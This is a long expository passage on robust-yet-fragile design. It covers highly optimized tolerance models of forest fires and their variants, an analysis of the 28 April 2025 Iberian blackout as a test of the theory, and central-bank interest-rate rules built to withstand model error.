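A forester who knows nothing about the sparks could leave two rows and two columns of the 32 by 32 grid empty, dividing the forest into nine patches of 10 by 10 trees. One spark can then burn at most 100 of the 900 trees, so at least 800 of the 1,024 sites keep their trees, which guarantees a yield of 0.78. The optimized forest averages more than 0.9, at least 0.12 above that guarantee, but this average depends on the forecast being right.

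On a larger grid this advantage almost vanishes. If a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 sites has an empty line every 100 sites in both directions, the firebreaks take up about 2 percent of the land and a fire burns about 0.01 percent of it, so the yield is about 0.98 for any pattern of sparks. Manning, Carlson and Doyle show in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* that the yield of such layouts approaches 1 as the grid grows, whatever the spark distribution. They regard this as a defect of the model, because real firebreaks cost money to cut and maintain even in a large forest.

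The HOT forest is fragile because it is optimized with scarce resources for protection. If firebreaks took almost no resources, a designer could protect every place about equally and would have little reason to rely on the forecast. More resources for protection can therefore reduce both expected losses and fragility, provided the designer uses some of them where no sparks are expected. Bode's integral, by contrast, imposes a tradeoff on a loop with given unstable poles that extra resources can't remove.

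### A designer who fears large fires

Newman and colleagues pointed out that maximizing average yield is dangerous even if the forecast is right and the firebreaks hold, because the power law's heavy tail means that a fire occasionally destroys most of the forest. They redesigned the forest for a risk-averse owner and called the result "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD.

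The owner's satisfaction after losing a share s of the forest is

$$u(s) = \frac{(1-s)^{\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

With α = 1, only the average loss matters, and the result is the HOT forest. Lower values make large losses count for more. At α = −3, losing half the forest is about 19 times as bad as losing a tenth of it, instead of five times. For any negative α, losing everything is infinitely bad. For a fixed budget of firebreaks, the best patch sizes satisfy

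$$p\,s^{3/2}\,(1-s)^{\alpha-1} = \lambda$$

where λ is the same everywhere and depends on the budget. For small patches the extra factor is close to 1, so they follow nearly the same rule as before. The factor becomes large only for patches that cover much of the forest.

Suppose the patches in a high-risk area each cover 0.005 of the forest, and sparks are 1,000 times rarer in a low-risk area. The risk-neutral designer makes the low-risk patch 100 times as large, or 0.5 of the forest. If the high-risk patches stay at 0.005, a designer with α = −3 reduces the low-risk patch to about 0.24, and one with α = −5 reduces it to about 0.20. Reducing the patch from 0.5 to 0.24 takes about 44 percent more firebreak per unit of area. On a fixed budget, the extra firebreak has to come from the high-risk area.

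The reduction in average yield was small. On a 128 by 128 grid with bell-curve sparks, Newman and colleagues found these mean yields:

| Design | Mean yield |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (α = 1) | 0.904 |
| Risk-averse (α = −3) | 0.900 |
| Strongly risk-averse (α = −5) | 0.888 |

The risk-averse designs eliminated total losses. Newman and colleagues caution that the trade-off could be worse in other models, or where firebreaks are more expensive.

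COLD penalizes large fires more than in proportion to their size, but it uses the same spark probabilities as HOT and does not treat them as uncertain. Newman and colleagues conjectured that it would still protect against changed sparks and faulty firebreaks. When the largest patches are smaller, a misplaced spark burns less, and a gap in a firebreak joins smaller patches. In the two-patch example, if sparks become equally likely to hit either patch, the expected loss is about 25 percent of the forest for the risk-neutral design and about 12 percent for α = −3. As long as the firebreaks hold, a single spark can burn no more than the largest patch, wherever it lands. But the mean yields in the table assume the original spark distribution, and Newman and colleagues did not report how those yields change when the distribution does.

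### Many owners instead of one designer

Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) later moved the sparks in a different kind of forest. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, they divided a 128 by 128 grid into equal squares with separate owners. Each owner planted trees to maximize the expected number of survivors on their own land, minus the cost of planting, and ignored the neighbours' losses. The number of owners ranged from one, which gives an ordinary HOT forest, to 16,384, with one site each.

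In the simulation, owners adjusted their planting in turn until the layout settled. Vorobeychik and colleagues then moved the centre of the lightning from the upper left corner to a random place, measured the total payoff again, and averaged over 30 to 80 such moves. The single-designer forest was much more fragile than forests with 16 to 1,024 owners. With fewer than 256 owners, the total payoff under the original lightning also stayed fairly close to the optimum in most settings.

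This is because each owner built firebreaks against fires from next door. A single designer would consider many of these wasteful because they are in places where lightning is unlikely. With as few as 16 owners, the firebreaks lay almost evenly across the grid, with little relation to the lightning, so when the lightning moved, the new strike area already had firebreaks. Neighbours sometimes built them jointly, without anyone planning for the forest as a whole.

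This supports the idea that an optimizer removes slack that would have helped in situations it did not consider. The owners kept the slack for selfish reasons, not to prepare for different lightning. But the largest fires became more common as the number of owners grew, the opposite of COLD's effect. In the extreme case of one site per owner and free planting, everyone has a reason to plant a tree, so the forest has essentially no firebreaks and one strike burns all of it.

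The experiment shows that spreading firebreaks out can make a forest less sensitive to changes in the pattern of lightning. It does not test the COLD conjecture, because the two remedies work differently: one limits the size of the largest patch, and the other makes the placement of firebreaks depend less on the forecast.

### Files, codes and real fires

The forest is a deliberately crude model, and Carlson and Doyle wrote that it was at best remotely connected with forest management. To compare HOT with data, they removed the grid and kept only three quantities. Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, call this the *probability-loss-resource model*. Event i has probability pᵢ and causes a loss lᵢ, which shrinks as the designer assigns it more of a limited resource, rᵢ. The designer minimizes

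$$J = \sum_i p_i\,l_i, \qquad l_i = \frac{c}{\beta}\left(r_i^{-\beta} - 1\right), \qquad \sum_i r_i \le R.$$

R is the total resource, c sets the scale of the losses, and β measures how steeply losses rise when resources are scarce. For β = 0 the loss is −c log rᵢ. The best allocation equalizes the expected benefit of one more unit of resource across all events, which gives

$$r_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

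If β is above zero and the data contain enough different sizes, the probability of a loss of size l or more falls roughly as l to the power −1/β.

Data compression is the case β = 0. A good code gives common symbols short code words and rare symbols long ones, so a symbol with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Short code words are the scarce resource, because no code word may be the beginning of another. This is Claude Shannon's theory of source coding, and it does not produce a power law.

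For web pages, Doyle and Carlson imagined dividing one long document into linked files. Users wait longer for large files, but too many links make a site hard to use. Cutting a one-dimensional document gives β = 1, and cutting a two-dimensional forest with one-dimensional firebreaks gives β = 2.

They compared these predictions with the code words from a compressed document, 130,000 web file transfers at Boston University in 1994 and 1995, and 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land between 1986 and 1995. They set β by the arguments above and fitted only c and R. All three matches were close. For the fires, a β of 3/2 instead of 2 fitted visibly worse, and the standard SOC forest, with an exponent of about −0.15, was even further off. Under that exponent, fires above 100 times a given size would be half as common as fires above that size, whereas the data suggest they are about a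 tenth as common.

The value of β also determines how dangerous a wrong probability is. Suppose a designer believes an event is 1,000 times rarer than a common one, but it turns out to be just as common. Each occurrence then uses about ten extra bits in a code, while in a forest it burns a patch about 100 times as large. Both designs are optimal for their forecasts, so optimality doesn't determine how badly a design fails when its forecast is wrong. Doyle and Carlson estimate that the loss from a mistaken forecast is at most about as large as the loss from the largest event, and that the danger is greatest for events with small probabilities, because they get few resources.

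### Two exponents for one forest

The forest model itself predicts an exponent of −3/2, but real fires have one of about −1/2, a mismatch that Newman and colleagues noted. When the minimum fire size counted increases 100-fold, the model predicts that fires will be 1,000 times rarer, but in the data they are only about ten times rarer.

The two HOT models agree on patch size but differ in how they add up the probabilities. With β = 2, large losses vary as probability to the power −2/3, as in the forest, so p varies as s to the power −3/2. In the forest model, −3/2 is already the exponent for the probability of fires of size s *or more*. Doyle and Carlson treat p as the probability of fires of *about* size s, so adding up all the larger ones changes the exponent to −1/2.

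Manning and colleagues traced the difference to the number of firebreaks. They studied a one-dimensional forest, a line that the designer cuts in a limited number of places, with sparks that become exponentially rarer along it. For a slightly altered cost that makes the problem solvable, each segment determines the next:

$$l_{i+1} = \frac{e^{\lambda l_i} - 1}{\lambda}$$

where λ is the rate at which sparks become rarer. With λ = 1, a segment of length 0.1 is followed by one of 0.105, so patch size changes almost smoothly. But a segment of length 1 is followed by segments of 1.7, 4.6 and 96. Where cuts are dense and fires small, the exponent is −2, as the continuous forest model predicts in one dimension. Where cuts are sparse and fires large, it is −1, as in the probability-loss-resource model.

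Records of real fires mostly cover large ones, so the sparse case seems the right comparison. The explanation is plausible, but Manning and colleagues worked it out in one dimension, and applying it to two-dimensional forests is an extrapolation. The explanation also assumes that the data combine many separately optimized systems, because a single system would have too few large patches to fill in the curve. The researchers knew of no clear example in which the data followed the steeper law.

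### What a power law shows about design

*The power of design* (Newman, 2000) introduced HOT to readers of *Nature* as a possible explanation for power laws in fields from economics to biology. A power law by itself is weak evidence of design, because the undesigned forest of SOC also produces one. It is also hard to establish that data follow a power law, because other heavy-tailed curves look almost the same over a limited range. Marković and Gros describe a reanalysis of several well-known data sets, some of which fit an exponential or log-normal curve better than a power law. They also show records of earthquakes, solar flares, wildfires and internet files, none of which follows a power law over its whole range.

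The lack of a power law doesn't rule out design either. A HOT forest with uniform sparks has patches of equal size, so all its fires are equally large. Shannon's codes are optimal and have no power law, and COLD is designed to cut off the tail.

The exponent and the way it changes are somewhat more informative. In HOT models the power law becomes steeper as the number of dimensions falls, whereas in critical models it becomes flatter. Doyle and Carlson found that brush fires in rugged parts of California, where the terrain divides the land into narrower strips, follow a steeper law than forest fires, which agrees with HOT. But they call their conclusions about fires much more speculative than those about codes and web files. In the historical record, fires from before people managed the forests have about the same exponent as recent ones, so foresters' firebreaks cannot be the whole explanation.

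Supporters of HOT reply that optimization doesn't need a human designer. *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response* interprets the "resources" of a wild landscape as ecological trade-offs between growth and resilience, which favour vegetation suited to the local pattern of fire. *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* (Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, 2002) models forests that mutate and compete, and these have to trade density against robustness even without a planner. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 2000) reports that even a small amount of design is enough to produce HOT states. These results make the theory more widely applicable but harder to test, because almost any adapted system could then count as optimized.

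Carlson and Doyle suggested that a better test is to disturb the system. If its behaviour changes radically when its parts are slightly rearranged, its surroundings change or random parts replace special ones, it is probably HOT. They list power grids and computer networks among the likely examples, but their clearest case is water flowing through a pipe in the laboratory. In a straight, smooth pipe, water can flow without turbulence at 100 times the Reynolds number (a measure that rises with speed) at which flow in a rough, twisting pipe becomes turbulent. But this turbulence-free flow is very sensitive to vibration and to slight roughness in the pipe wall.

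## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on a mild, sunny Monday, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds, and roughly 50 million people lost power. Carlson and Doyle had named power grids as likely HOT systems, so the collapse is a chance to test whether their theory explains a real failure better than ordinary bad engineering does.

The fullest evidence comes from the March 2026 report by a panel of 49 experts from ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors and describes it as Europe's first cascade driven by excessively high voltage. The Spanish government had published its own inquiry in June 2025, carried out by a committee with working groups on cybersecurity and grid operation. CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz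 del incidente eléctrico* (2026), from Spain's energy and competition regulator, summarises the finding that the system lacked enough fast-acting control to keep its voltage stable.

### What the grid was prepared for

Operators run a grid so that it can lose any one line, transformer or power station and keep working. Engineers call this the *N-1 rule*, because a grid with N components has to survive with N − 1. The rule's ambiguity set is a list of single failures. Software removes each component in turn and calculates the flows and voltages after the network has settled. Planners found no violations for 28 April, and regional coordination centres declared the system secure, according to Alba, a business school in Athens.

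Voltage depends on *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors supply it, which raises the voltage. A transmission line does both, but it absorbs much less when it carries little current, so lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so operators have to correct the voltage close to the problem.

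Spain had three kinds of equipment that affected grid voltage through reactive power. Conventional power stations adjust their reactive power automatically. Shunt reactors, which are large coils, absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. Wind and solar plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output regardless of voltage. Their inverters, the electronics that connect them to the grid, can respond to voltage, and those at Portuguese plants above 1 megawatt did.

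The last safeguard is protective disconnection, in which an overvoltage relay cuts off a plant or transformer when the voltage exceeds a set value, to prevent damage to the equipment. Spanish rules allowed the 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts for short periods, whereas the usual European limit is 420. But plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, as Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports. The highest permitted voltage was therefore at most 5 kilovolts below the level at which plants could disconnect. With a limit of 420, the margin would have been at least 15 kilovolts.

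### Two oscillations and their cure

The first oscillation began at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes, with voltage and power swinging at 0.63 hertz. Investigators traced it to the inverter controls of a plant in southern Spain. Some conventional power stations have stabilisers that damp such swings, but according to CNMC their engineers had tuned them to 0.15 and 0.2 hertz, the usual frequencies at which Iberia swings against the rest of Europe. The disturbance was therefore outside the set the stabilisers covered. Engineers already knew of this kind of disturbance, since inverters had caused unexplained oscillations in northern Scotland in 2021.

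At 12:19 a second oscillation started, at about 0.2 hertz. French and Spanish operators were familiar with it and had an agreed procedure for it. During the two episodes they reconnected ten lines, cut exports to France, disconnected some shunt reactors and switched a direct-current link with France to constant power, and the oscillations died away.

The first three of these measures also raised the voltage. The reconnected lines took current away from the other lines, the lower exports reduced that current further, and the disconnected reactors stopped absorbing reactive power. By 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts, within the rules, but only about 58 percent of reactor capacity was then connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a summary for the press.

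This step fits the robust-yet-fragile pattern better than any other that day. The operators handled a known disturbance well, but doing so used up protection against a different one. It resembles the controller whose higher gain guarded against a weak actuator but made it less tolerant of delay. The trade-off was partly avoidable, because some large generators had no stabilisers and those that had them damped the swings too little. Better damping would have left the operators with less to do.

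### Ninety seconds

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut output; small ones ramp down or disconnect | about 500 + 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to lose step with the rest of Europe; load shedding begins | |
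| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips | |

Changes in solar output are routine, so the first event was foreseeable, but the rules handled it badly. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate that the 500-megawatt reduction removed about 100 megavars of reactive absorption (a megavar is the reactive counterpart of a megawatt). The voltage was already rising, but because the plants' absorption followed their output, their absorption fell just when the grid needed it to increase. Over the same minute, net demand on local networks rose by about 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop solar systems, which operators could neither see nor control, were disconnecting.

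When the Granada transformer tripped on overvoltage, the 400-kilovolt network there was at 417.9 kilovolts, within even the stricter European limit. A relay may measure voltage on the other side of a transformer, where it can be too high while the transmission voltage is normal. The trip removed 165 megavars of absorption, and the Badajoz trips removed about 202 more. Including the earlier reduction, the grid lost roughly 470 megavars of absorption in under 80 seconds. Each loss raised the voltage at other plants and brought their relays closer to tripping.

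Many of these relays presumably did what their owners had set them to do, but the panel found settings below the levels the rules required, and some relays tripped at once instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. The panel couldn't establish a cause for most of the 928 megawatts lost in the last group. The evidence therefore points to badly set protection at least as much as to good protection with an unlucky side effect.

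Load shedding is a clearer case. As the grid lost generation, its frequency fell, and automatic equipment cut off customers to restore the balance, as it was designed to do in a power shortage. But cutting them off also reduced the current on the lines and removed loads that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Even so, Bialek reports that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. The panel's simulations also showed that more *inertia*, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe.

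The protective relays on the lines to France disconnected Iberia and kept the disturbance from spreading, without making matters worse.

The official scale for grid incidents gave little indication of the danger. A chapter of the panel's report, reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), notes that Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent above nominal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts this as a violation only after 30 seconds. None of the earlier oscillations violated the scale's criteria either.

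Albustami and Taha used simulations to test how much the relays contribute to such a cascade. On three standard test grids, they took the event with the largest predicted cascade and counted how many other plants tripped within a second.

| Test grid | Relays active | Relays removed | Plants respond to voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 39 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| NPCC | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| GBnetwork | 17 | 1 | 1 |

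No plant can trip with the relays removed, so the middle column counts plants whose voltage reached the tripping condition. Most of the trips in the first column therefore happened because other plants had tripped. The relays protect expensive equipment, so removing them is not a remedy, but the setup in the last column has nearly the same effect and keeps them. In a separate model built to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, a cut in renewable output blacked out the area, and letting plants respond to voltage prevented every trip. All these results come from simulations, and Albustami and Taha have not yet compared their method with field measurements.

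### Two accounts of the failure

The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), blames the generators. It says that plants disconnected before the voltage reached the legal threshold, and that conventional power stations did not absorb the reactive power they were required to. The operator had planned the day assuming that every plant would meet its obligations. It also argues that the events went far beyond what the N-1 rule covers.

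Critics complained that the operator had planned poorly, and Spanish utilities objected that grid operators' representatives sat on ENTSO-E's panel (Insurance Journal, 2025). Industry associations pointed out that renewable plants had no legal right to take part in voltage control at the time (Strategic Energy, 2025).

The panel's findings partly support each side. Several conventional generators matched their required reactive power less than 75 percent of the time. But the rules set no standard for how fast generators should respond and no financial penalty for falling short, and the operator did not monitor the shortfall in real time. Only ten conventional plants were available for fast voltage control, fewer than usual because of a fire at one plant, whose replacement had not connected in time. Few of the ten were in the south-west, where most of the solar plants were.

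Red Eléctrica's N-1 argument is weaker than it sounds, because the initial loss of one transformer and 355 megawatts is the kind of failure the rule covers. The total went far beyond a single failure because other plants then disconnected as the voltage rose. Albustami and Taha note that the standard N-1 check examines settled transmission voltages and leaves out the thresholds of relays inside plants. It therefore treats failures as separate even when a shared voltage can link them. Each failure on the list may have been safe in the model, but the model was misspecified because it left out how one failure leads to the next.

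In April 2026 CNMC opened a case against the operator for alleged "very serious" breaches of electricity law, and five cases against each of the big power companies for alleged "serious" breaches. As of August, Bialek knew of no results.

### Is a power grid a HOT system?

Parts of the case fit Carlson and Doyle's description. Spain's grid was efficient and highly structured, it had coped with many ordinary faults, and it collapsed under a disturbance that would seem small. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren write that none of the worst earlier incidents, in 1977, 1987 and 1994, blacked out the whole Iberian system. Engineers had also studied low voltage much more than high voltage. Plants had to ride through sudden voltage drops, and the emergency plans dealt mainly with falling frequency.

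The theory was built around an optimizer, but no single party optimizes a national grid. Owners choose relay settings, the operator switches lines, and markets set schedules. CNMC says several bodies have overlapping powers over the rules, and that on some matters it is unclear who may change them. *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Morão, 2026) traces the root cause to institutions rather than technology.

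One reply is that firebreaks appear without a central designer in noncooperatively optimized tolerance, the version of the forest model with many owners. But those divided forests were usually less fragile than a single designer's, and that result probably doesn't carry over to overvoltage. A firebreak on one owner's land also protects the neighbours, whereas a solar plant that disconnects to save its own equipment stops absorbing reactive power and exposes its neighbours to a higher voltage. Separate owners can therefore set their plants to disconnect too readily, and a single designer who counted everyone's losses would have reason to add delays or raise the thresholds.

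Large blackouts are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Both HOT and self-organized criticality predict such a heavy tail, so the tail alone doesn't favor HOT. Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and colleagues found this pattern in North American records and reproduced it with a model in which demand grows slowly and engineers strengthen the lines that overloaded in the last blackout. In the model, growth pushes the grid towards its limits and the stronger lines pull it back, so it settles near a critical point without anyone designing it to.

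A single blackout can't decide between two theories of how blackout sizes are distributed, and the size of this one depended almost entirely on where the isolated grid ended. The details of the cascade seem to favour HOT slightly, because the outcome depended on particular settings in particular places and not only on how heavily loaded the system was. The lines were lightly loaded, while the model by Carreras and colleagues is about overloads.

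But specific weaknesses don't show that anyone optimized the grid, and there is good reason to think nobody did. In a HOT system, a designer who removes one fragility has to give up some performance or some protection elsewhere. In Spain, 614 renewable installations totalling about 28 gigawatts could already follow voltage instructions without further investment, according to figures the operator gave CNMC. Using them would have cost little compared with a blackout, so Spain was not at the limit of what its equipment could do. The unused control function and neglected relay settings were ordinary engineering and regulatory failures.

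The case supports a modest version of the robust-yet-fragile account. The measures against oscillations made the grid more vulnerable to high voltage, and the load shedding worked against its purpose because its designers had prepared for a different emergency. The other causes can be explained without that account. Damian Cortinas of ENTSO-E spoke of a "perfect storm" (Euronews, 2026). Albustami and Taha distinguish the exact path of the failure, which would have been hard to predict, from its mechanism, whose elements were visible beforehand. Their view seems more accurate, since thin margins, manual reactors and fixed power factors were all known, and a wider ambiguity set could have included their interaction.

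### Changes to the rules

Red Eléctrica proposed a reform of voltage control in July 2021. After two pilot projects, CNMC approved a revised procedure in June 2025, a few weeks after the blackout. It allows renewable plants to volunteer to follow voltage instructions in real time, and the operator began authorising them in October. In July 2025 the government approved new reactors and *synchronous condensers*, free-spinning machines that supply or absorb reactive power as needed. A broader "anti-blackout law" failed in parliament the same month, according to PISM's *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*.

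In late September 2025 the operator warned CNMC of rapid voltage swings that stayed within the legal limits but could disconnect many plants at once. CNMC approved emergency changes on 20 October and revised them in January 2026, subject to review within a year. The changes make schedules firmer ahead of time, so plants need fewer abrupt corrections. The operator has also required more plants to change their output gradually.

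ENTSO-E's panel recommends that Spain keep to the European range of 380 to 420 kilovolts, automate its shunt reactors, check relay settings and prepare its emergency plans for fast voltage rises. These recommendations are voluntary. CNMC wants operators to take account of voltage before they apply the procedures against oscillations. Red Eléctrica has proposed limiting how fast the voltage may change, in addition to the existing limits on how high or low it may go.

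## Interest-rate rules designed to withstand model error

A central bank raises its interest rate to slow spending and lower inflation, or cuts it to do the reverse. Unlike grid operators, who know the physics of their equipment, it can only estimate how strongly the economy will respond. Many economists have concluded that a bank facing this uncertainty should change its rate less. If hedging against model error always led to less action, a decision-maker that hedged might be cautious even about errors it had never considered.

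### Brainard's principle

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, gave the classic argument for doing less. In a simple version, a policymaker chooses an action u, the outcome is βu, and the target is 1. The policymaker does not know β, the strength of the policy, but does know its average, β̄, and its variance, σ². The expected squared error is

$$E(\beta u - 1)^2 = (\bar\beta u - 1)^2 + \sigma^2 u^2.$$

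The first term is the square of the average miss. The second is unpredictability that the action itself creates, and it grows with the size of the action. The best compromise is

$$u = \frac{\bar\beta}{\bar\beta^2 + \sigma^2},$$

which is smaller than the action that would hit the target on average. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, points out that uncertainty about outside shocks has no such effect, because those shocks add the same variance whatever the bank does.

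If β is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, its average is 1 and its variance is 1/12, so u is 12/13, or about 0.92.

A minimax policymaker with the same range chooses u = 1. For any u, the largest error occurs at one end of the range, and the two ends give equal errors only when u is 1. In this example, hedging against the worst case means acting as if β were known to be 1. The table gives the squared error for these choices and two others.

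| Action u | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (do nothing) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 0.92 (least expected error) | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 3.1 |
| 1 (least worst error) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 4 |

If β is really 3, both policymakers do worse than if they had done nothing, and the minimax policymaker does worse than the other. A minimax policymaker who had widened the range to 0.5 to 3 would have chosen 0.57, but would have made a larger error if β turned out to be 1.

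Barlevy derives the general rule that, if β is certain to be positive, the minimax action is 1 divided by the midpoint of β's range. The bank therefore acts less when β might be much larger than its best guess, and more when β might be much smaller. For a range from 0.1 to 1.1, the minimax action is 1.67. If β is actually 3, which is outside that range, the squared error is 16.

If β might be negative, meaning the policy could have the opposite of its intended effect, the minimax action is to do nothing. It changes abruptly from u = 1 when β is between 0.01 and 1.99 to u = 0 when β is between −0.01 and 2.01, although the worst losses of the two actions differ by only about 2 percent in either case. Barlevy concedes that such a rule has a "tail-wagging-the-dog aspect", because a tiny gain in the worst case can outweigh large losses everywhere else.

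Even Brainard's milder caution has critics. Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) describes a model in which a central bank that responds weakly to inflation ends up changing its interest rate as much as it would have otherwise, but with inflation further from target. In a version where people take time to learn about the shock behind the inflation, the bank can start cautiously but must eventually set the same rate as it would have without caution. The paper quotes Jerome Powell, who defended caution as chair of the US Federal Reserve: "when unsure of the potency of a medicine, start with a somewhat smaller dose." That approach seems wise if inflation is stable, but less so if it gets worse while the bank waits.

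### An ambiguity set made of probability models

A range with sharp ends is a crude description of what a bank doesn't know. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, start instead from one *reference model*, which gives a probability to every outcome, and surround it with other probability models. They measure how far each one lies from the reference by its *relative entropy*:

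$$R(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i in the reference model, and qᵢ is its probability in the alternative. R is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. An imaginary opponent picks the alternative that is worst for the bank, as in the game behind H-infinity control.

*Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) discusses two ways to restrain the opponent. Under *constraint preferences*, the opponent may use any model whose relative entropy stays below a limit. Under *multiplier preferences*, the opponent may use any model but incurs a penalty of θ for each unit of relative entropy, so a smaller θ means the bank is more concerned about model error.

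The bank still needs a value for the limit or for θ, and Hansen and Sargent propose setting it using *detection-error probabilities*. A detection-error probability is the chance that a statistician with the available data would pick the wrong one of two models. If that chance is high, the bank cannot use the data to rule out the alternative model and has reason to guard against it.

Suppose shocks have a standard deviation of 1 and average zero in the reference model and 0.2 in an alternative. With 100 quarters of data, a statistician who picks the likelier model is wrong about 16 percent of the time. If the alternative's shocks average 0.5, the error probability is 0.6 percent. A central bank that guards against models with an error probability of at least 10 percent would include the first alternative and leave out the second. With 400 quarters of data, the error probability for the first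 falls to about 2 percent and it drops out too, so the ambiguity set shrinks as data accumulate.

This is a disciplined way to choose the size of the set, but it doesn't account for the damage a model would cause. Relative entropy also excludes any alternative that gives positive probability to an event to which the reference model gives zero probability. The ratio q/p is then infinite, and so is R, so no finite limit or penalty can admit that alternative.

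The βu example shows what this can mean. The uniform distribution from 0.5 to 1.5 gives β = 3 zero probability. A bell curve with the same average and variance gives values of 3 or more a probability of about two in a trillion. Without an opponent, the best action is 0.92 under both. With an opponent and θ = 0.05, the choices are very different:

| Reference distribution for β | Action | Squared error if β = 1 | Squared error if β = 3 |
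|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.98 | 0.001 | 3.7 |
| Bell curve | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Under the uniform distribution, more fear of model error moves the action up towards 1. Under the bell curve, it moves the action towards zero, because the opponent can shift probability to extreme values of β. Any action above about 0.55 would then let the opponent raise the loss without limit, even after the penalty is subtracted. So whether the hedge protects against β = 3 depends on the tails of the reference distribution, which data can rarely determine.

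Hansen and Sargent (2015), in *Four Types of Ignorance*, ask whether such doubts support Milton Friedman's advice against fine-tuning the economy. The answer depends on what the policymaker doubts, as Uhlig (2015) summarizes in a comment on their paper, also titled *Four types of ignorance*. Doubt about the distribution of β calls for more caution than Brainard's kind of uncertainty. General doubt about the distribution of the shocks changes nothing if β is known, though a specific form of that doubt calls for caution again. With multiplier preferences and doubt about β, the response can shrink towards zero as the deviation from target grows.

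Uhlig doubts that ease of detection is always the right test. In one example, β is nearly always 1 but might be 1,000. The reference model gives 1,000 a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the alternative gives it about 1 in 400. The relative entropy is about 25, roughly the same as moving the mean of a bell curve by seven standard deviations, so a bank with a reasonable limit on relative entropy would ignore the alternative. A single draw of 1,000 would reveal the mistake, but by then the bank would have acted and caused a huge loss. Statisticians could easily detect this alternative in a long record, but central banks often have short ones, and the disasters they fear most are rare. Uhlig adds that being cautious can mean acting decisively, as when a truck is coming at a driver on a narrow road.

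### Rules that react more strongly

When economists first applied robust control to monetary policy, most of them found that a bank worried about its model should react *more*. Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, examined this result with a two-equation model of the US economy by Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson. In it, output above its normal level raises inflation, and a high interest rate, after subtracting inflation, lowers output. The bank follows a rule named after the economist John Taylor:

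$$i = g_\pi\,\pi + g_y\,y.$$

Here i is the interest rate, π is average inflation over the past year, and y is the *output gap*, the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. All three are deviations from target or normal values. The two coefficients set how strongly the interest rate responds to inflation and the output gap.

| What the rule prepares for | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
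|---|---|---|
| Taylor's original proposal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Random shocks, with a correct model | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Worst mix of shocks and model errors, H-infinity | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| The same mix, limited at every moment | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Model errors only, which may change over time | 3.2 | 2.3 |

If inflation rises by one percentage point, the H-infinity rule raises the interest rate by 6.42 points, more than twice as much as the rule that trusts the model. Onatski and Stock explain that a central bank is in an especially bad situation when the economy is unstable by itself and hardly responds to interest rates. A strong response limits the damage in that case but makes the economy more volatile if the model was nearly right. A policymaker who follows the H-infinity rule worries more about losing control than about creating extra volatility, which is what worries Brainard's policymaker.

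The pattern has exceptions. When Onatski and Stock allowed only errors that stay fixed over time, the rules that tolerated the largest errors responded less to inflation. In a simpler model where only the effect of output on inflation was uncertain, ordinary optimal rules tolerated errors as large as any rule could. Onatski and Stock prefer the set behind the table's last row, arguing that the H-infinity set mixes up shocks with model errors, so its worst case can consist of bad shocks alone.

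Onatski and Williams later estimated the uncertainty from data and suggested that earlier researchers had found aggressive rules because they overemphasized uncertainty about slow movements in the economy. Barlevy gives a simple example of this uncertainty. Suppose a fraction ρ of each shock carries over to the next period, and the bank offsets a fraction a of the last shock before it sees the new one. If ρ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the minimax value of a is about 0.77, above the midpoint of 0.7. Underreacting to a persistent shock does more harm than overreacting to a brief one, because the persistent shock continues into later periods.

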